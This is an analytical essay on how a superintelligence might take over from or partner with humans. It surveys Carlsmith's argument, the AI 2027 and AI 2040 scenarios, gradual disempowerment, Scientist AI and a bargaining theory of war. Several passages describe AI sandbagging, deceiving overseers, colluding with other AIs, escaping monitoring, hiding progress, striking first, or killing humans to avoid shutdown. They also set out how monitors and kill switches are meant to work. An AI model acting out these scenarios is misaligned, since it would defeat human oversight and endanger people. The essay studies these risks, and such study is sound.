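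An AI that cares about humans might still seize power if it had enough to gain. Suppose its goal is to run scientific experiments, each worth one point, and it counts the end of human control as a loss of 1,000 points. It would leave people in charge if seizing power allowed 500 extra experiments, but it would take over if seizing power allowed a million, even though it cares about people equally in both cases. A modest concern for humans might therefore be enough to restrain a weak system but not a superintelligence, which could do much more with the same power. A rule that no gain could outweigh would solve this problem, provided that developers could train an AI to follow it.

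Researchers have examples of training that went wrong. In one, developers rewarded an AI for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, developers wanted an AI to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys instead and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that seeks the fastest cure for cancer and gives everyone tumours to test more drugs.

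Thorstad thinks such cases depend on systems too simple to understand what people want. He gave Russell's task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, and asked if it would infect everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argued in June 2026 that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal was nearly as severe as a takeover would require.

The GPT-4o exchange is good evidence that language models can recognise a monstrous plan, but much weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act with real power and a strong incentive. Thorstad accepts that an AI aiming to disempower people would have good reason to hide it, so we should expect a polite refusal from both a safe system and a deceptive one. His bank example also starts with a man who already has decent values, and the two sides disagree about whether training will reliably give an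 ASI comparable values.

Thorstad may also ask for more than the argument needs. He looks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use do so. If a thousand AIs each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of trying, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would try. In practice the chances would not be independent, because many of the systems would be copies of one another. If only one did try, the other 999 might help people stop it.

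Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion between the two. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot tell which of its options would bring more power. For example, whether a larger army or a larger laboratory gives its owner more power depends on what the owner wants to do. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, so it is a poor guide to a weak AI today and a better one to an ASI. Even so, an ASI could still turn down the chance to take such power.

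### Two endings for one scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how a takeover might happen. An American company called OpenBrain develops Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and seeming honest, and it treats its official rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. An older model, Agent-3, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added to their workings, which suggests they had been holding back. OpenBrain's safety researchers raise the alarm, and a joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

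In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it builds up influence by being useful. Politicians and generals consult it for hours a day, and those who refuse fall behind rivals who use it. In 2028 it persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same case in Beijing about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones in which AI directs the factories. Human workers build them at first, following instructions through smart glasses, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

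In 2029 the two governments agree to end their arms race by replacing both AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to serve everyone. But the two AIs have struck a bargain with each other, and Consensus-1 serves their goals. Presidents and managers still appear to lead, and most people have large incomes without working. In mid-2030 the remaining humans get in the way of its factories, and Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

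People in this story lose both kinds of leverage that Mohseni describes. They lose the ability to harm the AI when it becomes too trusted and too deeply embedded for anyone to switch off, and the ability to withhold something from it when robots replace the workers in the zones. The arms race that made uplift so dangerous also gives the AIs their factories and weapons.

The "slowdown" ending starts with the opposite vote, again by six to four. Researchers isolate Agent-4's copies and question them separately, and the copies contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4down and develops less capable models whose reasoning people can read. The president merges the leading American AI projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. An enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, takes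 control. The full committee's orders outrank any single member's, and members can read each other's conversations with the AI to prevent secret plots.

This second ending is uplift because humans still give the orders, but only ten to twenty people do, and some of them privately dream of taking over the world. A note compares the committee to the AIs in the other ending, since each group ends up able to shape all later generations as it pleases. A citizen with no seat on the committee is far better off under it than under an AI that would kill them, but the difference between an unaccountable committee and a benevolent AI is much smaller.

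According to its website, *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy and recommends neither ending. Its assumption that one company would dominate the race already looks questionable. No company was dominating by the start of 2026, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) begins with OpenBrain only a month ahead of two other American companies. With rivals that close, a company that paused to investigate its AI could lose its lead within weeks. However, a single AI would also find it harder to win alone against two others of similar strength.

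### Displacement without an attack

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose power without any AI scheming against them. In their view, states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they cannot function without them. A company needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to adopt it and pass it on. This gives people some influence even where they have no vote. If AI could fill all these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after humans, even if no one had set out to harm them.

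Automating work might lead to a state that can ignore its citizens. A haulage firm, for example, could replace its drivers and dispatchers with AI because its competitors have done so and cut their prices. Accountants, teachers and engineers could be replaced for the same reason. Any firm that kept its human workers would lose business, so people could be pushed out of the economy without anyone deciding that they should be.

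Government revenue falls next. Suppose a government raises 75 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers spend. If wages fall by half, it loses about 37 units just as millions of people need support. It makes up the difference by taxing AI companies, and a handful of them soon provide most of its income.

When workers provide most of a government's revenue, schools and clinics are partly an investment, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies become the main source instead, a new power station for a data centre brings in more revenue than a new school. Ministers may still care about schools, but they no longer have the same financial reason to fund them, and the companies can threaten to move abroad.

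Citizens would also lose the means to resist their government. A general strike would be little threat if hardly anyone's work mattered, and robot police would not refuse orders to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, with AI writing the manifestos, running the campaigns and advising voters. But because the state would no longer need its citizens' taxes, labour or obedience, a government that lost an election could ignore the result with few consequences.

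This alone could leave a small group of humans in charge, which would be a grim form of uplift, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competition to weaken that group as well. A minister who overrules better advice from a machine will tend to lose to one who follows it. This pressure would be strongest with an ASI, because the further an AI surpasses humans, the more people lose by relying on their own judgement. People could keep all their formal titles after they had stopped making the decisions.

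Economic and cultural changes could reinforce changes in the state. As people's share of income fell, firms would have less reason to make things for them and more reason to make chips and generators for each other. AI companions and AI-made entertainment could also change what people want and which laws they would support. In the past, a custom that ruined the people who practised it tended to die out with them. That check would be much weaker if machines could keep a culture going without people.

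Oil states offer the closest historical comparison. Governments that live on oil can often do without broad taxation, and many give their citizens little say. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), argue that AI could change the incentives of governments and companies everywhere in the same way. Norway is an important exception, as it was a stable democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and used the money to build a public fund. Retired people also do little paid work but often have considerable political influence. Both cases suggest that people can keep their political rights when they are not needed economically. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegian workers and soldiers, and pensioners have working relatives who expect to retire one day, so neither case tests a society in which no one is needed.

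Ownership might protect people as well. If citizens held shares in the AI companies, they would have an income and a shareholder vote without working. Aligned AIs could also act as cheap, tireless advocates, warning their users about laws that would reduce their influence. Kulveit complains in a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), that such reassurances tend to hide the problem by moving it elsewhere. People thinking about the economy expect the state to fix it, while people thinking about the state expect something else to keep the state accountable. The complaint is reasonable, because a law protecting shareholders works only if the state enforces it. But it doesn't show that every safeguard would fail together, and citizens could set up many of them early, while governments still needed their taxes.

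The extent of the displacement is also uncertain, since new tasks for people might keep appearing. Thorstad mentions work in which the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes kinds of disempowerment and asks whether the worst would occur. Losing most jobs, for instance, differs from losing the power to change the government. AI has not yet made any state stop needing its people, so the case rests on incentives and imperfect comparisons.

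### Wards and the oppressed

If an ASI did come to rule, people's lives would depend on what it did with them and on whether they accepted its rule. Zweibelson sorts people along two axes. The first is whether they are "witting", meaning they understand their relationship with the AI well enough to take part in its decisions, or "unwitting", meaning they cannot follow what it is doing. The second is whether they are willing to go along with the relationship or resist it.

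| | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Witting** | People who work with AI and understand its part in decisions | People who understand the arrangement and oppose it |
| **Unwitting** | Protected wards of a superior AI | People whom a superior AI oppresses |

Armed forces today are mostly in the top row. Success with AI makes soldiers more willing to work with it, while facing an enemy's AI, or seeing an AI fooled, makes them less willing. As the machines improve, people move from the top row to the bottom because they can no longer keep up. Drawing on expert surveys that Bostrom reported, Zweibelson tentatively places that shift between 2040 and 2080, and rule by a superior being between 2075 and 2100. In *AI 2027*, people lose control almost half a century earlier. Zweibelson also allows that the superior beings might be technologically enhanced humans, and that ordinary people could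 then become wards of a human elite.

A protected ward might have excellent medicine, safety and leisure, but would have no way to make the ruler keep providing them. The oppressed would live under the same ruler without accepting it. Zweibelson expects some people to resist the approach of such a system through treaties, protests or even sabotage, as radical environmentalists did in the 1990s. He doubts that they could do much after an ASI took over the security forces. He also thinks bans on technology have a poor record and might drive research underground or into countries that don't object.

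The chart records how people feel about their ruler, which is a poor guide to how safe they are. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, most people in 2029 are willing and unwitting, and they trust Consensus-1 more each week that passes without treachery. The chart classes them as protected wards, although they are dead a year later. An ASI skilled at persuasion could also move people from the unwilling column to the willing one without treating them any better.

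Whether a secure and comfortable life as a ward would be a catastrophe depends on one's values. Someone who cares mainly about health and happiness might welcome a kind ruler, but someone who cares about self-government would not. The sixth premise in Carlsmith's argument is that it would be a catastrophe, and he gave this a probability of 95 per cent, whereas the superforecasters gave it 40 per cent. Carlsmith does not think humans have a deep right to rule over AI, and he accepts that sharing power with it may eventually be right, but he objects to AI systems imposing that future on people who never chose it.

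### Reasons to keep, ignore or kill people

The simplest reason for an ASI to keep people is that they are useful. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book on AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) imagines a fairly dim AI planning to enslave humanity. It would have people build power stations, make chips, dig up rare earths, carry microphones everywhere and put their weapons under its control, while believing that the machines served them. Stock jokes that people already do this, willingly and quite cheaply. An ASI would therefore have little reason to get rid of them.

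That reasoning holds only until robots can dig the mines and build the chips more cheaply than people can, and people are racing to develop those robots. Stock also takes the building of data centres as a sign that people serve AI, but for now people build them because other people pay for the results.

An ASI might also preserve humans for moral reasons. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow. It might treat humans well in the hope that its own, even more powerful successor would do the same for it. It might preserve them as insurance, in case biological minds have experiences that machines cannot reproduce. It might also protect them as a precaution, as British law protects lobsters and octopuses because they may be able to suffer. Van Belle has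 high confidence in these three ideas. He has little confidence that greater consciousness would make an ASI more moral, or that it would feel any duty to humans as its creators.

Even the favourable principles could leave people ranked fairly low. Van Belle also has high confidence that an ASI would put its own needs before those of less sentient species, much as humans do. He says that no empirical evidence supports the list and that his confidence levels are subjective. The list assumes that an ASI would be sentient and would act on moral beliefs, so it does not apply to an ASI that feels nothing. The hope about successors has a further weakness, because a successor need not copy its predecessor's behaviour. Carlsmith considers it unwise to rely on such reasoning to make much more powerful systems treat people kindly.

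Being kept by a superintelligence can be a bad outcome. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 stores scans of its victims' brains and breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices approving of its work. *AI 2027* says these creatures are to humans what corgis are to wolves.

Stock thinks an ASI might prefer to leave Earth, because machines do well in a cold vacuum and badly in wet conditions, and space has far more energy and material. People and machines would then have little to fight over. But an AI would have to start from Earth. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 first covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels because that is the quickest way to get to space. An ASI could also kill people through indifference, if it ignores what its factories do to the air, the water or the climate. Stock himself notes how little people worry about destroying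 a hornets' nest.

Carlsmith points out that an ASI might also kill people deliberately if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. It would have some military advantages. It could keep backup copies of itself, biological weapons would not affect it, and it might have no homeland for people to retaliate against. People would have the advantage that the world's infrastructure is built for human needs.

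Stock does not expect any of this to happen, but describes how an ASI could attack people through that same infrastructure. It could wait a hundred years while people put it in charge of their transport, food, factories and electricity, and then switch itself off everywhere at once. The ASI would be using shutdown, humanity's best-known safeguard against an AI, as a weapon. Many people would probably survive the resulting collapse, especially those who could grow their own food.

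## What would a partnership between humans and a superintelligence consist of?

The proposed versions of partnership are easiest to tell apart by what happens when humans and the ASI disagree. Suppose an ASI designs a dam that would prevent deadly floods, and the people of the valley vote against it. They have real power if their vote is final, but if the ASI builds the dam anyway for their own good, it is acting as a kind ruler.

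Three of the versions come from Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Roughly, LeCun wants machines that obey people, Hinton wants machines that care about them, and Bengio wants machines with no goals of their own.

### Machines that defer to people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes giving a machine a single aim, to satisfy human preferences, but leaving it unsure what those preferences are. It would have to learn them by watching what people choose. Its uncertainty would give it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because their objection is evidence that its plan is bad.

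Suppose the machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that the dam would be worth 10 points to people and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −20. Building it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, provided that people can tell whether the dam is good for them, because they will approve it if it is and reject it if it isn't.

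The advantage of asking shrinks as the machine learns. If it becomes 95 per cent sure that the dam is good, and expects people to misjudge such plans a quarter of the time, asking is worth about 6.9 points and building without asking 8.5. A superintelligence that understood people very well could therefore have less reason to listen to them. It might still defer if people cared a lot about making their own decisions, since overruling them would then itself be a harm.

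LeCun would build deference into the machine's design. In the systems he describes, people set an objective and the machine searches for a plan to achieve it, but fixed guardrails rule out some plans, however well they would work. His suggested guardrails include submission to humans and empathy. Such a machine would leave the valley alone because people told it to, even if it were certain about the dam.

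Writing the guardrails is the hard part. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and his co-authors, compares it to drafting laws. Defining acceptable behaviour without listing every case seems impossible, and people who gain by getting round a law work hard to find loopholes. A superintelligence could search for loopholes far more thoroughly.

In both versions people set the goals and the machine does most of the work. Humans remain in charge, but not necessarily all humans. The valley and the national government may want different things, and a machine that obeys only its owner could also fight its owner's wars, as in the uplift scenarios.

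### Machines that care for people

Hinton doubts that people could keep a much smarter machine submissive. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News, describes Hinton's alternative: building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it values people's well-being as a mother values her child's. A baby can't force its mother to do anything, but its cries have a great deal of influence over her because she cares about it.

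This relationship would not require people to contribute anything, so it could survive even after robots had taken over all their work. But people would also have nothing to withhold if the ASI came to care less about them. The relationship would depend entirely on the ASI's goals, and Bengio's group points out that researchers still don't know how to set an AI agent's goals reliably enough to avoid unwanted behaviour.

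Even if the care lasted, the mother would make the decisions. She takes a crying child to be vaccinated, and an ASI with the same attitude might well build the dam. Children usually grow up and take charge of their own lives, but people might never catch up with an ASI. Unless its care included a strong wish for people to govern themselves, the ASI would be a kind ruler, which counts as subjugation here. Mothers also favour their own children, so a country might build an ASI devoted only to its own citizens.

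Rafizadeh suggests that a superintelligence might be kind even if nobody designed it to be. He argues that humans evolved amid scarcity and tribal conflict and may be projecting their urge to dominate onto machines that need not share it. He adds that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. But he admits to using an unusual definition of intelligence, and if it already includes kindness, the observation is weak evidence about a machine that excels at science and strategy. A machine that lacks the human urge to dominate could lack human kindness too. Rafizadeh accepts that catastrophe is possible and that nobody has observed a superintelligence.

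### Machines without goals of their own

Another reason Bengio's group has to avoid relying on a bargain with an ASI is that negotiation needs a balance of power. An ASI that could destroy people without risk to itself, and needed them no more than an invasive species needs the native species, would keep negotiating only as long as it wanted to.

This is a strong argument against relying on threats and trade alone to restrain an ASI with its own goals. But it doesn't show that all weak parties fare badly, since a child can be treated well without a military deterrent. The argument therefore matters most if alignment fails.

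The group proposes building a very capable AI that has no goals of its own to negotiate for. The group would train this "Scientist AI" to explain the world, whereas companies train today's AI agents to achieve goals in it. One part would generate theories that might account for the data, and a second would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. If asked about the dam, the AI might estimate that the chance of a deadly flood in the next fifty years is 30 per cent without the dam and 2 per cent with it, and people would then decide what to do.

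Predictions can change events. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election, for example, might persuade supporters to stay at home. To prevent the Scientist AI from steering people this way, its designers suggest asking it what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no effect. That should make hidden manipulation harder, but it would also make some answers less useful, since people usually ask for forecasts so they can act on them.

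Bengio and his co-authors foresee three uses for the system. Scientists could use it for research, including designing experiments. It could check the actions that other AIs propose and block any that carried too high a risk of harm. It could also help researchers build a safer superintelligence, so some people might treat it as a step towards a different partnership.

People would set the level of risk at which the guardrail blocks an action, and that choice would be difficult. Suppose they allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. If AIs took ten million actions a day, each just under the limit, the rule would still permit about ten deaths a day.

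A system without goals can also become part of one that has them. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to bankrupt a rival or win a war, and have a simple program carry out each answer. Bengio's group acknowledges that some people might deliberately release dangerous agents for profit or to do harm. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer agents, which can do a whole job without waiting for instructions.

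Scientist AI would leave humans with more power than Hinton's proposal would, but it is only loosely a partnership, because the machine would have no interests and so could not gain anything. As Mohseni's model implies, any bargain would be with whoever controlled the machine, and a citizen without access to it might have very little power.

### People who become part machine

Humans might also try to keep up by enhancing themselves with drugs, genetic changes or implants that connect the brain to a computer. Elon Musk has promoted the implants made by his company Neuralink as a route to a kind of symbiosis with AI. So far, people with paralysis have used them for tasks such as moving a cursor, which is far from thinking at the level of a superintelligence.

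In this version, people would contribute their values and judgement, and the machine would contribute speed and memory. The two would stay together because neither could easily leave. If this worked, humans and ASI would have less need for a treaty, since some of the most capable minds would be partly human.

However, the biological part of a combined mind could slow it down. Suppose a machine thinks a hundred times faster than a brain, but one tenth of every task still has to pass through the brain. A task that takes a person 100 hours would take the combined mind about 11 hours, 10 of them in the brain. The combined mind would be about nine times faster than a person, while the machine alone would be a hundred times faster. Companies and armies would be under pressure to send less and less through the brain, until the human contribution hardly mattered.

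Enhancement could also divide humanity. Some people would be unable to afford it, and others would refuse it for religious or medical reasons. Ordinary people might then become wards of an enhanced elite, as Zweibelson suggests. If only the enhanced members of the valley's council could follow the arguments about the dam, everyone else would have to trust them. Free access would help people who couldn't afford enhancement, but others would still refuse it. A company that could update or switch off the implants would also have power over the enhanced members themselves.

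### Accommodation in both directions

The proposals so far concern how machines should fit in with people. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that people should also align themselves with the needs of intelligent machines. He asks what responsibilities people have to their possible "synthetic descendants", and sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable systems. He wants alignment to help machines understand what, or perhaps who, they are.

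He argues that people are too quick to rule out machine thought, though he doesn't claim that today's chatbots are conscious. Even the human brain may not sound like something that can think when it is described as a network of about 90 billion cells that respond to electrochemical signals. Researchers have also found patterns inside language models that seem to correspond to particular concepts. This may be evidence that the models represent the world, but a model could represent hunger in great detail without being hungry.

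Degroot's version comes closest to a partnership, because each side could ask something of the other. If the ASI wanted the dam for its electricity as well as for flood control, people in the valley might accept a smaller dam in return for a share of the power. The relationship would depend on mutual respect, perhaps supported by legal rights for AIs. Van Belle suggests that an ASI might treat humans well in the hope that its own successor would treat it similarly. If the ASI does reason that way, mutual respect is somewhat more likely.

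An important limit of the comparison with colonialism is that developers at least partly shape what an AI wants, whereas colonised peoples had their own aims and societies before the colonisers arrived. Developers could try to make an AI whose needs were easy to satisfy, but someone might reasonably object that this is a more thorough form of domination. Counting every copy's needs as much as a person's would also be a problem, because an AI that could copy itself a billion times might outvote a country overnight.

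The argument from Bengio's group about negotiation also seriously challenges this version. Treating an ASI fairly may be right if machines have interests, and it would give the ASI one less reason to fight. But if the ASI became strong enough to take whatever it wanted, having treated it fairly would protect people only if it cared about fairness. The people in the valley would need some way to hold it to the agreement about the smaller dam.

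### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, moves through several of these relationships in turn. Kokotajlo and five co-authors published it in July 2026 as a sequel to *AI 2027*. Its "Plan A" scenario delays superintelligence by about ten years, to 2040. The group told Axios' *First look* (2026) that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready. It presents Plan A mainly as a recommendation, and describes it in its announcement as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

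In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to slow down AI research and force companies to publish how they train their models. This lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no single company or government controls the only powerful AIs. The deal also includes a way to reverse much of the growth in computing power if the agreement breaks down.

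Neither government has to trust the other, because inspectors track the chips used for advanced AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies make these chips, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory to data centres that both countries audit. Investigators find most of the older chips through sales records and by looking for buildings that use huge amounts of electricity. The plan estimates that a country could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage with them.

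Companies keep improving their AIs, up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when the AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment, medicine and other problems. People don't fully trust the AIs at first. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from other companies watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors. If an AI came close to escaping, people would be ready to trade with it, which is a small step towards the accommodation that Degroot wants. Alexander says these controls would not hold a superintelligence, so the pause has to come before anyone builds one.

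In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes the alignment work. Researchers would first develop AIs that were honest in every situation they could test, though perhaps not in entirely new ones. They would then use a billion of these AIs, thinking at a hundred times human speed, to look for provably safe designs. If the search failed, governments could extend the pause indefinitely.

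An indefinite pause would also have risks. Alexander notes that arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and that better chips and software would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. A government might then have to choose between a failing agreement and a superintelligence it didn't trust.

### Who could stop the machines?

The two countries would enforce the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each gives the other a way to destroy any data centres it builds after the agreement. The rival might hold a kill switch. Alternatively, the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. Both sides would arrange this in advance, unlike the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Computing power might grow ten or a hundred times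 during the deal, so without this arrangement a new race would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees some merit in an arrangement that he says would let any one of two to five powers shut down much of the world's computing, as thezvi quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He prefers this to a system in which a few powers could cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. Ordinary people would still have no way to trigger a shutdown themselves.

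The same switches could give governments leverage over the AIs, but using them might become extremely harmful. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario have paid jobs. Machines produce most of what people need, so destroying the new data centres could cut off people's food and medicine as well as disabling the AIs. As with an ASI that runs the electricity grid, the more a country depended on the machines, the weaker its threat to shut them down would be.

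People would live on a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 each in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic case weak even for someone who accepts the technological case. thezvi also thinks the growth forecasts are optimistic, but argues that the main recommendations would survive slower growth. A large dividend alone would not give people power. Kokotajlo recognises that governments would have less incentive to care about citizens whose work they no longer needed, the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe.

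Transparency is meant to let outside experts inspect how a company trained its AI and look for hidden loyalties to a chief executive or president. Kokotajlo compares it to food labels, but admits that it would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. Citizens would still need courts, elections and officials willing to act on what the inspections revealed.

### Objections to the plan

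The writer Ramez Naam, whom thezvi quotes, accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but thinks its restrictions would produce it. He says the controls violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Much of this dispute depends on whether superintelligence is near. Buterin would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI would remain an ordinary technology, but would lean towards it if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He feels unable to tell which to expect.

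Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries instead that Plan A would not be strict enough. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to convince themselves of wrong answers, and doubts that they would stop when the evidence warranted it. He would prefer a complete shutdown, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade governments to order one. Kokotajlo's group considers a shutdown less stable than Plan A, because countries would have little to gain from staying in the agreement.

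China might also reject a deal that locked in an American lead. Some critics quoted by thezvi think it would accept nothing less than equality, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. The scenario includes terms meant to make the deal more equal, such as shifting each country's share of the world's robots. Alexander thinks China might welcome an enforced tie if it believed it was losing.

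The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at between 5 and 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. On those figures, the chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe is only about 4 to 17 per cent. These are guesses by people who favour the plan. Kokotajlo calls it "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

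### The handover

In the scenario, people are satisfied by around 2040 that the AIs are fully aligned, and they hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president still makes everyday decisions, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for a president attempting a coup. The AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterwards, though Alexander says they could wait until 2100 if they needed that long to make it safe.

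Until the handover, people have real power because they can withhold computing power from the AIs, retrain them and extend the pause. Afterwards, the valley could probably still reject its dam, but because the AIs let humans run the policy layer, as Astral Codex Ten puts it. If the AIs changed their minds, people would have no obvious way to take back control. Kokotajlo himself expects power over the AIs to become most or even all of the power there is. If the AIs were as well aligned as the plan assumes, life could be very good, but the arrangement would be closer to benevolent rule than to partnership.

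The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, wants a slower handover, and thezvi says its writers would prefer one too. Governments could also hand over less, for example by requiring both a human and an AI to approve any nuclear launch, so that the AI could stop a reckless president but couldn't launch by itself. To keep a partnership after 2040, people would need a similar veto over the AIs' control of armies, factories and data centres, and some way to enforce it against a superintelligence.

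## Would humans and a superintelligence fight or reach a settlement?

Humans and a superintelligence could want very different things and still avoid war, as most rival states do. In an interview for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, a researcher says that scholars now see war more as a failure of bargaining. People often explain wars by what the attacker wanted, as when they attribute the Second World War to Hitler's desire for territory. But rivals always have something to disagree about, and this kind of explanation leaves open why they sometimes cannot divide it peacefully.

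War here means any large, sustained and violent conflict with a purpose. The AI side could be one superintelligence, a swarm of identical copies or a group of different AIs acting together. Humans might attack mainly by shutting down data centres.

### Why rivals usually prefer a deal

The political scientist James Fearon set out the bargaining theory of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing to roughly the division a war would produce on average.

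The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to humans and AI. Suppose the two are competing for a pot of resources. A war would destroy 20 per cent of it, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each side on average. Because a war would destroy part of the pot, both sides would do better with any division that gives each more than 40 per cent, so they could agree on anything between 40–60 and 60–40.

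A settlement can be very unequal, because a side that would do better in a war can demand more. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1 per cent of the world's wealth, the AI would expect to end up with about 98 per cent by fighting, so humans could keep 2 per cent at most in a settlement. That share would be twice everything people have today if the AI had made the world a hundred times richer, but it would leave them nearly destitute if the AI had added little.

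Rational rivals can still go to war if they disagree about who would win. If humans and the AI each believe they have a 70 per cent chance, each side expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no division can give both of them 56 per cent. With a smaller disagreement, they could still settle. If each side put its chances at 60 per cent, each would expect 0.48 from fighting, so both would prefer an even split.

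The other main cause is a commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal but one cannot trust the other to keep it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) focuses on this cause, which can lead to war even when both sides know exactly how strong each of them is.

### A deal that both sides want but cannot make

In this invented example, humans and an AI compete for a prize, such as control of the world's computing power, that is worth 1 in each of two successive decades. They can fight in either decade, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning in the first decade but only a 20 per cent chance in the second, because the AI is improving. The AI proposes each division of the prize, and humans either accept it or fight.

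If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they make peace, the AI can give them at most the whole prize for the first decade, which is worth 1. In the second decade, fighting would be worth only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1 to them, so the AI would have no reason to offer more.

| | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| The most generous peace humans can count on | 1.1 | 0.9 |
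| A deal that would suit both | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The AI would much prefer peace to war, even if it had to give up the whole first decade's prize. Both sides would be better off than in a war if humans got 1.4 and the AI got 0.6. The AI could deliver this split by handing over the entire prize in the first decade and 0.4 in the second. But by the second decade it would need to give only 0.1, and both sides know this in advance. Humans therefore attack, even though neither side has misjudged anything or wants war for its own sake.

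Whether humans would fight or settle depends on how fast power shifts. If they would still have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war later, they could expect 0.4 in the second decade and up to 1.4 altogether, so they would accept peace. Making war more destructive would not necessarily prevent it. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, war now would be worth 1.2 to humans, while peace would give them at most 1 because their threat to fight later would be worth nothing.

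Humans are most tempted to attack while they are still clearly stronger. If they had only an even chance of winning now, war would be worth 0.9 to them, and the AI could easily offer more. Their attack could be as mild as switching off a system before it became dangerous. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide its progress or, as Goldstein notes, to strike first. It would help if humans could keep some of their strength, for example by building data centres that governments could destroy, as in *AI 2040*.

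### Why AI could make bargaining harder

Goldstein argues that disagreement about the odds and commitment problems are both unusually likely between humans and AI. He first argues that the outcome of a war would be hard to predict. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. Humans and AI also have no past wars with each other to learn from, and much of the fighting might be over control of computer networks. Engineers have limited insight into how an AI reaches its decisions, and its behaviour can change in unfamiliar situations.

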